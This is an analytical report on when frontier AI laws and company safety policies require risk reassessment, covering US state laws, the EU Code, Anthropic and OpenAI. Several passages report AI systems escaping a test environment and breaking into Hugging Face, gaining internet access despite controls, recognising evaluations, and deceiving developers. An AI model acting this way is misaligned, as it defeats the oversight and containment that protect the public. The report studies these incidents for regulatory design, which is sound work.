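# Fixed annual reviews versus event-driven reassessment in frontier AI regulation

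## What the laws require, and what sets each duty in motion

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Three American states have passed such laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its main duties don't begin until 2028. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

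All of these rules rely heavily on the developer's own judgement of risk. A company tests a model, decides that the danger is tolerable with certain safeguards, and releases it. That judgement can become outdated when engineers train the model further or connect it to new tools, when users find ways round the safeguards, or when researchers devise better tests that reveal abilities the old ones missed. These laws therefore need a rule about when the company must reassess the risk.

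Legislators have two basic ways of writing that rule. A calendar-based review falls due on a date or after a set interval, whatever has happened in the meantime. An event-driven reassessment falls due because something happened or new evidence appeared, and the event, measurement or finding that makes it due is the trigger. A duty can also have both a trigger and a latest date, usually "whichever is sooner", which makes it a combined design. (How often legislators revisit the definitions in the laws themselves is a separate matter.)

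The state laws apply to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, the companies behind such models whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. California uses the same definition, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of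 the two acts, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### The framework and the assessment of a model

A safety framework, which the state laws call a "frontier AI framework", is the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, lists ten topics the framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from an assessment, the use of outside evaluators, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

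A risk assessment applies those general rules to one model. Staff test the model, compare the results with the thresholds, and conclude whether the safeguards are enough. Frontier AI law sets separate timetables for the framework and for each model's assessment, so a company can review either without reopening the other, much as a bank might review its lending policy every January but reconsider a particular loan when the borrower misses a payment. A reader told that a law requires "annual review" therefore still has to find out what the company reviews.

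### California: a date for the framework, a release for the model

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework "at least once per year" and to update it "as appropriate". Only the review is compulsory, so a developer that finds its framework adequate can leave it unchanged. It need not publish anything to show that the review took place.

A developer must publish a new version of its framework only when it makes a material modification, and it then has 30 days to publish that version with a justification. SB 53 does not define a material modification, so the developer also decides what counts as one. An alarming test result does not start the 30 days unless the developer changes the framework in response, for example by rewriting a threshold.

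An outside event requires an update only if the developer's framework makes it a trigger. One of the ten topics is how the developer revisits and updates the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The developer writes those criteria. One company might promise an update whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, while another might promise one whenever management thinks the risks have changed. The word "any" arguably allows a framework with no such criteria at all. The clause still has some force, because a developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. But developers have little incentive to write precise criteria, since vague ones commit them to very little.

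Release triggers the duties that apply to individual models. A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in the system card or model card that companies commonly publish with a new model. A modification is substantial if it meets the test in the developer's own framework for when a change requires a new report.

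Suppose a model has been on the market for ten months and its developer has not modified it. SB 53 sets no date by which the developer must assess it again. The yearly duty applies to the framework. A conscientious reviewer would presumably ask how well the framework's rules had worked for models already in use, but the section does not require a new assessment of those models.

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" if it communicates that schedule in writing. This duty covers only the assessments that exist, and the developer's framework again determines how often it makes them. The neighbouring section 22757.13, reproduced by the legal database Counsel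 Stack, requires the office to set up a confidential channel for the summaries.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, a duty triggered by events rather than a recurring date. They have 15 days to report an incident, as Cooley notes, and 24 hours to disclose one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An incident is reportable if death or injury results from theft of or tampering with model weights or from loss of control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm. It is also reportable if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

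Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody has yet come to harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not be a reportable incident under this wording. A report does not by itself oblige the developer to revisit its framework or its assessment of the model involved, unless the developer has made incidents one of its own criteria for an update. The California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

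### New York and Illinois: the same template, with additions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Its timing rules largely copy California's. Section 1421, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats the yearly framework review, the 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification, the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and the developer's own criteria for updates. One difference in wording may matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a Californian one describes how the developer "approaches" it. A regulator could cite New York's wording against a framework whose criteria for updates lack substance, but nobody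 can test that argument before January.

The original act required large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance and to publish a redacted version of the result. Cooley reports that the amended act drops both requirements, in line with California.

Section 1422 departs further from the model. It gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Internal-use summaries are again due every three months by default. Cooley describes this provision as matching California's, but a Californian developer notifies the state of its alternative schedule, while a New York developer must get the agreement of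 the new office within the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act. That office can also make rules, including, as Cooley points out, rules on additional reporting or publication. New York could therefore tighten its timetable without a new statute, whereas California's administering agency has no comparable power.

Section 1428 combines a fixed schedule with event triggers. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information in the statement changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. For the company's safety rules, New York's lawmakers wrote a simple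 yearly duty instead.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely tracking the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports this. It has the same yearly review, 30-day deadline and report on release. It also adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its requirement that the agency agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. Developers must renew the disclosure statement every year instead of every two. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, so the first yearly reviews will come later than the act's start date suggests.

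Illinois also requires an outside audit, which New York dropped. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The audit report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*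 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies run a trial audit before the duty begins.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a test of compliance with the act's framework requirements. The yearly review is one of those requirements, so an Illinois auditor will have to establish whether it took place. Neither the California nor the New York law assigns that task to anyone outside the company. However, the Illinois act gives an auditor no grounds to fail a company that has faithfully followed a weak framework.

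In New York and Illinois, a developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. The attorney general in either state can seek as much as $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law, and as much as $3 million each time after that. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrides any of these laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would displace state AI laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act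 to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a House bill on 23 July. The bill would bar new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are almost exactly the areas the three state laws cover. But on 19 November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and preserve state laws more protective than the bill.

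### The EU Code: dates and triggers together

The European arrangement is the most elaborate, and the only one of the four that ties the review of a company's safety rules to events as well as to a date. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can meet those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories answer to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's part on systemic risk, includes a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under these obligations.

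Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must carry out a framework assessment, which checks whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment is due when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence "has been or will be materially undermined", or 12 months after it placed the model on the market, whichever comes sooner. Because the wording includes "will be", a company that can see such a change coming already has grounds. The measure's examples of sufficient grounds are a planned change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make a model's risks unacceptable, serious incidents or near misses indicating that the risks could be unacceptable, and a material change in the risks themselves, as when safeguards lose their effect. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, and one at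 a competitor with a similar model counts.

Unlike the American yearly review, this assessment has prescribed contents. To assess the framework's adequacy, the company must consider how it develops, releases and uses its models now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. To assess its adherence, it must record every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plan remediation where it risks further departures. If the framework changes as a result, the company must send the AI Office the new version, unredacted and with a log of the changes, within five business days of approving it internally. If the framework doesn't change, the assessment does not automatically go to the Office, but the company must keep records of its key decisions in case the Office asks for them.

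In between, Measure 1.2 requires the company to run lighter evaluations of each model, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. The company's framework must describe and justify these points. The company may define them by training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses when it answers, or the model's affordances, meaning the tools and access that its setting gives it. The company may also define them by time, so a trigger point can be a date. The results of these evaluations and of monitoring after release, together with information about serious incidents, determine whether the company must broaden its assessment or start a full one.

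The conclusions go into the Model Report, in which the company justifies to the AI Office why one model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which the state laws do not require. For example, a company that argues its model is safe to release because the model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen must say what sort of finding would invalidate that argument. SB 53 also lets a developer write its own triggers, but those govern updates to a general document, while the triggers under Measure 7.2 are specific to one model and the reasons for releasing it.

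Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. One example is when one of the stated conditions comes about. Others are a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances; a material change in how people use it or build it into other systems; serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model; and developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, including the arrival of materially better methods. A signatory therefore cannot narrow its duty by listing only a few conditions, whereas a developer in California can do so by drafting thin criteria.

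The deadline for an update depends on its cause. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the update and the full risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market. If the company instead discovers grounds for an update, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them, which is vaguer than the text's other terms.

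Measure 7.6 also requires the company to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for a model that is among its most capable on the market. The update is based on a full assessment, though the company may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The company may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified. The first exception depends only on the model, so it can apply even when outsiders have learned to defeat the model's safeguards. In that case, the six-month deadline no longer applies, and an update depends on the company noticing that it has grounds for one.

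The AI Office receives Model Reports with only the redactions that national security law requires, and receives each update within five business days of its confirmation. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report immediately. The public receives only summaries from signatories, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, whereas the American laws require a public report on every new frontier model.

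Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for incident reports by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights must be reported within five days even if no one has been harmed. Near misses don't require an incident report, but they can trigger both a framework assessment and a Model Report update.

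### The duties side by side

In most of the rows below, the developer decides whether the trigger has occurred. The duties differ far more in who learns of that decision than in who makes it.

| Duty | Date | Trigger | Who decides | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework review (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | At least yearly | Any criteria in the framework | Developer | Nobody outside, unless a material modification follows; in Illinois, also the auditor |
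| Publication of a changed framework (all three states) | None; 30-day deadline | Material modification | Developer | Public |
| Transparency report on a model (all three states) | None | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer | Public |
| Internal-use risk summary (all three states) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None | Developer sets the schedule in California; the agency must agree in New York and Illinois | State agency, in confidence |
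| Incident report (all three states) | None; deadline of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | Developer; members of the public may also report | State agency; in Illinois, also the attorney general |
| Outside audit (Illinois from 2028) | Yearly | None | Independent auditor | Public, agency and attorney general, with redactions |
| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois from 2027) | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | Transfer of ownership or material change | Developer | State agency, which publishes a list of filers |
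| Framework assessment (EU Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months | Reasonable grounds to doubt adequacy or adherence | Developer | AI Office, if the framework changes; otherwise on request |
| Lighter evaluations (EU Measure 1.2) | Optional, as one kind of trigger point | Trigger points in the framework | Developer | Developer; AI Office through the Model Report where relevant |
| Model Report update (EU Measure 7.6) | Every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Reasonable grounds to doubt the justification | Developer | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
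| Serious incident report (EU Measure 9.3) | None; deadline of 2 to 15 days | Serious incident involving the model | Developer | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

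## The case for reviews on fixed dates

Developers decide for themselves whether most triggers have occurred, so under an event-driven rule they can legally go years without a review. Supporters of fixed dates point to this weakness. A review due on 1 March is due even if nobody at the company has noticed a change in the risks, or if those who have noticed would rather not admit it.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more intrusive arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Both papers come largely from GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, and both compare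 scheduled reviews with event-driven ones and with ad hoc reviews that a company commissions when it likes. They focus on voluntary arrangements, but most of their reasoning applies equally to a legal duty.

### What a schedule offers

Fixed dates prevent people with an interest in the result from deciding when to hold a review. Both papers suggest that a company free to choose the timing will invite reviewers when it expects a good report. Triggers only partly solve this problem. In the event-driven version Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer has to tell the evaluators that a trigger has occurred. Many of the changes that matter are visible only from inside the company, such as a new permission for the AI agents it uses in its own research. The developer and evaluators may then disagree about whether the change warrants a review.

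An outsider can also tell when a company has missed a date, such as when a report due in June hasn't appeared by July. Showing that a company ignored a trigger is harder, because a regulator must first establish that the trigger occurred, usually from the company's own records. Homewood and colleagues argue that a known schedule gives people outside the company more confidence that compliance will last. But a fixed date is only this easy to enforce if the review produces something outsiders can see, which the yearly framework reviews in California and New York don't have to do.

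Some risks grow in steps too small to count as events. Users share slightly better prompts, engineers improve the software through which a model uses tools, and a company exempts one more customer from a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, whose written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 2% of the time early in training and more than 20% of the time later in training. A trigger can catch such a rise only if someone has chosen in advance which quantity to watch and what level should prompt a reassessment. Regular testing also requires choosing the quantity, but reviewers can see the trend and judge it afterwards. Homewood and colleagues similarly argue that a company's lapses in following its framework can build up undetected if it goes a long time without a release or an incident.

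Regular reviews also let evaluators compare successive results and check whether the company has fixed the weaknesses they found last time. The comparison depends on consistent tests, which are hard to maintain in this field. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often.

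The last advantage is that both sides can book staff, workspace and security checks in advance, and reuse the arrangements next time. An unscheduled investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026 ran into difficulties. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, were studying how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. As Charnock and colleagues recount, the evaluators planned two days on site and needed six. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Earlier scheduled reviews would not have removed all of these difficulties, but they would probably have left the evaluators with some working access and some knowledge of the company's systems.

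Homewood and colleagues concede that widely spaced reviews may be inadequate when the technology changes so fast, while very frequent ones tire the organisation and cost more than they are worth. They also accept that staff may behave better temporarily when they know a review is coming. Charnock and colleagues concede that a fixed date may fall at the wrong time, for example in March, when there is nothing to examine, rather than in May, when there is a great deal.

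Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months in both of the more demanding packages they offer companies. They acknowledge that event-driven reviews would focus scrutiny on the riskiest periods. But they expect companies to resist any review that could delay a release, and they think a firm with many models might find the triggers burdensome. Charnock and colleagues regard periodic reviews, with follow-up after events, as a stopgap until evaluators can be present continuously.

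### Anthropic's move to periodic Risk Reports

Anthropic has tried both approaches, and its experience is the closest thing to a test of them at a frontier developer. It first published its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Until February 2026, the policy based the timing of a full assessment mainly on how much more capable a model had become.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model met that test if it had at least four times the effective compute, meaning that it performed as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier model would have with at least four times the training compute. Effective compute reflects both the number of training operations and the efficiency of the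 training methods, so doubling each would be enough.

A model also met the test once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. These included better prompting and better software for running the model as an agent, which can bring out new abilities in a model after its main training. Anthropic measured these improvements "in calendar time" because it had no metric for their effect. The policy therefore already combined fixed timing with event triggers, using the six-month interval in place of a trigger that the company could not measure.

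If neither condition held, no further testing was necessary, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order an assessment. If either did, staff had to map the likely threats, test the model without its safety training, and forecast how capable it might become with further improvements, ideally all within about a month. They then had to show that the model was well short of the policy's capability thresholds. One of these was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If staff could not show this, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. If it could not strengthen them, even with interim measures, it had to restrict the model's use and further training.

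Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the fourfold rule with a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic has released anything new. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It sets out the evidence and safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe notable changes in safeguards since the previous report and revisit decisions made since then to use riskier models internally. Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and turned its most demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace.

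Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the day the new policy was released (Karnofsky, 2026). His main complaint was that the thresholds carried such heavy consequences that they distorted the assessments. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Anyone assessing risk under those rules would constantly have had to argue that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, summarise the problem as an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

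The thresholds were also hard to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Another threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the policy's update log that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold had come to require more subjective judgement than the company would like.

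Karnofsky also preferred recurring reports because of a benefit he had seen. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, he saw colleagues who wanted to loosen a safeguard stop to consider that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Having to explain it put some pressure on them without forbidding the change. This is an insider's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if staff know that another report is coming.

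Critics mostly attacked what Anthropic had given up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter under Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that the reports improve transparency, especially about internal models. They still worry that Anthropic judges its own work, chooses most of the redactions, and must get an outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text does little to ensure that the reports are good. A company could publish them on schedule and include very little of substance.

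### Whether the trigger failed

Karnofsky's stated objection is to thresholds that could force the company to stop, not to the fourfold rule, so the episode doesn't show that triggers fail. A trigger for reassessment need not force a stop. If a fourfold rise had obliged Anthropic only to repeat its tests and publish the results, staff would have had much less reason to avoid finding that it had happened.

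The fourfold rule had a different defect. It relied on tracking effective compute, and Anthropic described how to do that as an open research question. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so it needed the six-month limit to catch improvements made afterwards. This argument for fixed dates probably applies to other companies too, because any trigger based on a model's capability needs a reliable measure of capability. Anthropic's difficulty with the research threshold suggests that capability gets harder to judge as models improve. The episode is much weaker evidence against triggers such as a theft of model weights, a published method of defeating a safeguard, or the connection of a model to a new tool, which staff can recognise without measuring capability.

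Anthropic also kept some triggers. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a published analysis when the company released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than those in the latest Risk Report. It also required one within 30 days of finding that an internal model posed significant additional risks. The policy as it stood in July 2026 keeps both duties in revised form under the name "off-cycle updates". These triggers are less precise than the earlier ones. An outsider with the right data could have disputed a claim that effective compute had risen only 3.5 times, but would find it much harder to dispute Anthropic's judgment that a model is not "significantly" more capable. The schedule limits the damage from a wrong judgment, because any model still on public release must appear in the next Risk Report even if Anthropic decided that it did not warrant a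 separate update.

### Shortening the interval

Even supporters of annual review admit that a year is a long time in frontier AI. They reply that this objection applies only to the length of the interval, which legislators can just as easily set at three months. Some rules already use shorter intervals, including three months for the state laws' summaries of internal-use risk and six months for the EU Code's updates to Model Reports. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed findings at least quarterly.

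Homewood and colleagues instead recommend a 12-month interval, even for companies that put continuous compliance ahead of cost, because the benefits of more frequent reviews may not justify the burden. The two papers may disagree partly because they focus on different risks. Whether staff follow written procedures probably changes more slowly than what the company's AI agents can do and which systems they can reach. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference by pairing the Risk Reports with a roughly annual outside review of procedural compliance.

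Anthropic also found that reviews can be too frequent. Its original policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, or sooner if effective compute rose fourfold. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It said the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. The explanation is credible, even though a company has an obvious interest in a longer deadline. Some of the evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, but Anthropic did not blame the deadline for that.

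Frequent reviews are easiest to sustain when each can build on the last. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, and the EU Code also allows some reuse. But if a report mostly repeats old findings, developers can miss a new danger as easily as if they had written no report.

The 2024 extension is also relevant to who should set the interval. Anthropic missed its deadline and then gave itself a longer one, which a company can do when its policy is voluntary. Such loosening is not unusual. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A developer cannot change a date set by statute unless the statute allows it, as California's does for internal-use summaries.

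## The case for reassessing when something changes

A review date set in advance is a guess about when a risk will change. Supporters of event-driven reassessment argue that legislators don't need to guess, because they already know most of the causes of such changes. Models become more capable, companies connect them to new tools or offer them to new users, and safeguards stop working. On this view, a company should reassess the risk when one of these things happens and otherwise spend its effort elsewhere.

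A review of OpenAI held in May 2026 would have been too early to examine two developments from that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in the following weeks its staff found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes both developments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

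Event-driven reassessment also makes better use of scarce specialists. Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and confirming that an old model hasn't changed takes time they could spend testing a new one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* similarly says that the detail of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk at that point in the model's life.

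The argument from timing is probably stronger. A review before a release can still change the decision, but three months later customers already depend on the product, which makes the decision harder to reverse. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back. Homewood and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. In both of their more demanding packages, a company delays certain actions until it complies with key parts of its framework. But they prefer a yearly schedule, under which a company could release a model in February, before a March review could delay it.

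### From if-then commitments to current policies

AI companies began writing rules of this kind into voluntary safety policies in late 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how they work. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the paper, had helped develop the idea and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

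Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests this might mean a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10%. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies rely on easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to manage the real task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore describes a buffer, where safeguards become due when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

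He saw this as a compromise between people who disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Those who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expected none for a long time could agree to the same rule because it would require little of companies beyond testing until such a model appeared.

A duty to reassess is less demanding than an if-then commitment, which requires safeguards. But a company can keep an if-then commitment only if it tests at the right moments, so policies containing these commitments also had to address timing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features company policies share.

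Writing the condition down early also helps because people get used to gradual change, and a yearly reviewer who compares a model with last year's may find each step unremarkable. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a condition someone might have written in 2020, to pause if AI appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and the post concludes that companies should now pause. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that a condition written in 2020 would have forced a discussion. However, a company that is free to rewrite its thresholds can still get used to gradual change.

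Karnofsky later objected to thresholds because of the threat of a forced pause, which a duty to reassess need not include. But he had already conceded in 2024 that if-then commitments work better for discrete catastrophes than for harms that build up through many small incidents.

### Five kinds of trigger

Current policies contain five kinds of trigger: a capability result, growth in compute or performance, a change in access or use, an incident or near miss, and a failed safeguard.

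A capability result is a test score or expert finding that a model can do something dangerous. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Uncertain early evidence about Astra led OpenAI to run more evaluations, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The result meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

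A trigger based on growth in compute or performance can prompt a reassessment before anyone knows what the model has learned to do. Naver, the South Korean internet company, included such a trigger in its 2024 AI Safety Framework, which calls for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if a system's performance has risen sixfold. This rule depends heavily on how the company measures performance. A model that already solves 20% of the problems in a test, for example, can never score six times higher on it. Measuring training compute instead avoids that ceiling but misses improvements made after training, which is partly why Anthropic's fourfold rule also needed a time limit.

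A change in access or use can raise a model's risk even when its weights stay the same. OpenAI built its latest procedure around such changes. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

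The weights alone are a poor guide to a model's risk, because the risk also depends on what the model can reach. During research the model works in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure. Before staff use begins, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Before a public release it runs further evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use. Reviews of this kind are the hardest to overlook, because the company itself makes the change that triggers them and can delay that change until the review is finished.

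An incident or near miss provides evidence that doesn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, makes a serious incident one of the grounds for updating a Model Report. OpenAI also considers incidents elsewhere in the industry, among other factors, when it assesses the framework itself. However, serious incidents come late, after harm has occurred. Near misses can provide much the same information without the harm, if someone recognises and records them.

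A failed safeguard calls for reassessment even if the model and its users have stayed the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new methods of attack, or better software for running a model, can make existing protections inadequate even if the model's capabilities stay the same. OpenAI's November policy calls for an investigation whenever a safeguard fails, whether or not anyone is harmed. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model in training at OpenAI had gained limited internet access on 20 September despite the controls meant to prevent it. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

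### Triggers that come from the assessment itself

Triggers chosen from a general list may not fit a particular model. A more principled method starts from the company's own reasons for thinking the model safe enough. The assessment lists the changes that would make those reasons fail, and each one becomes a trigger.

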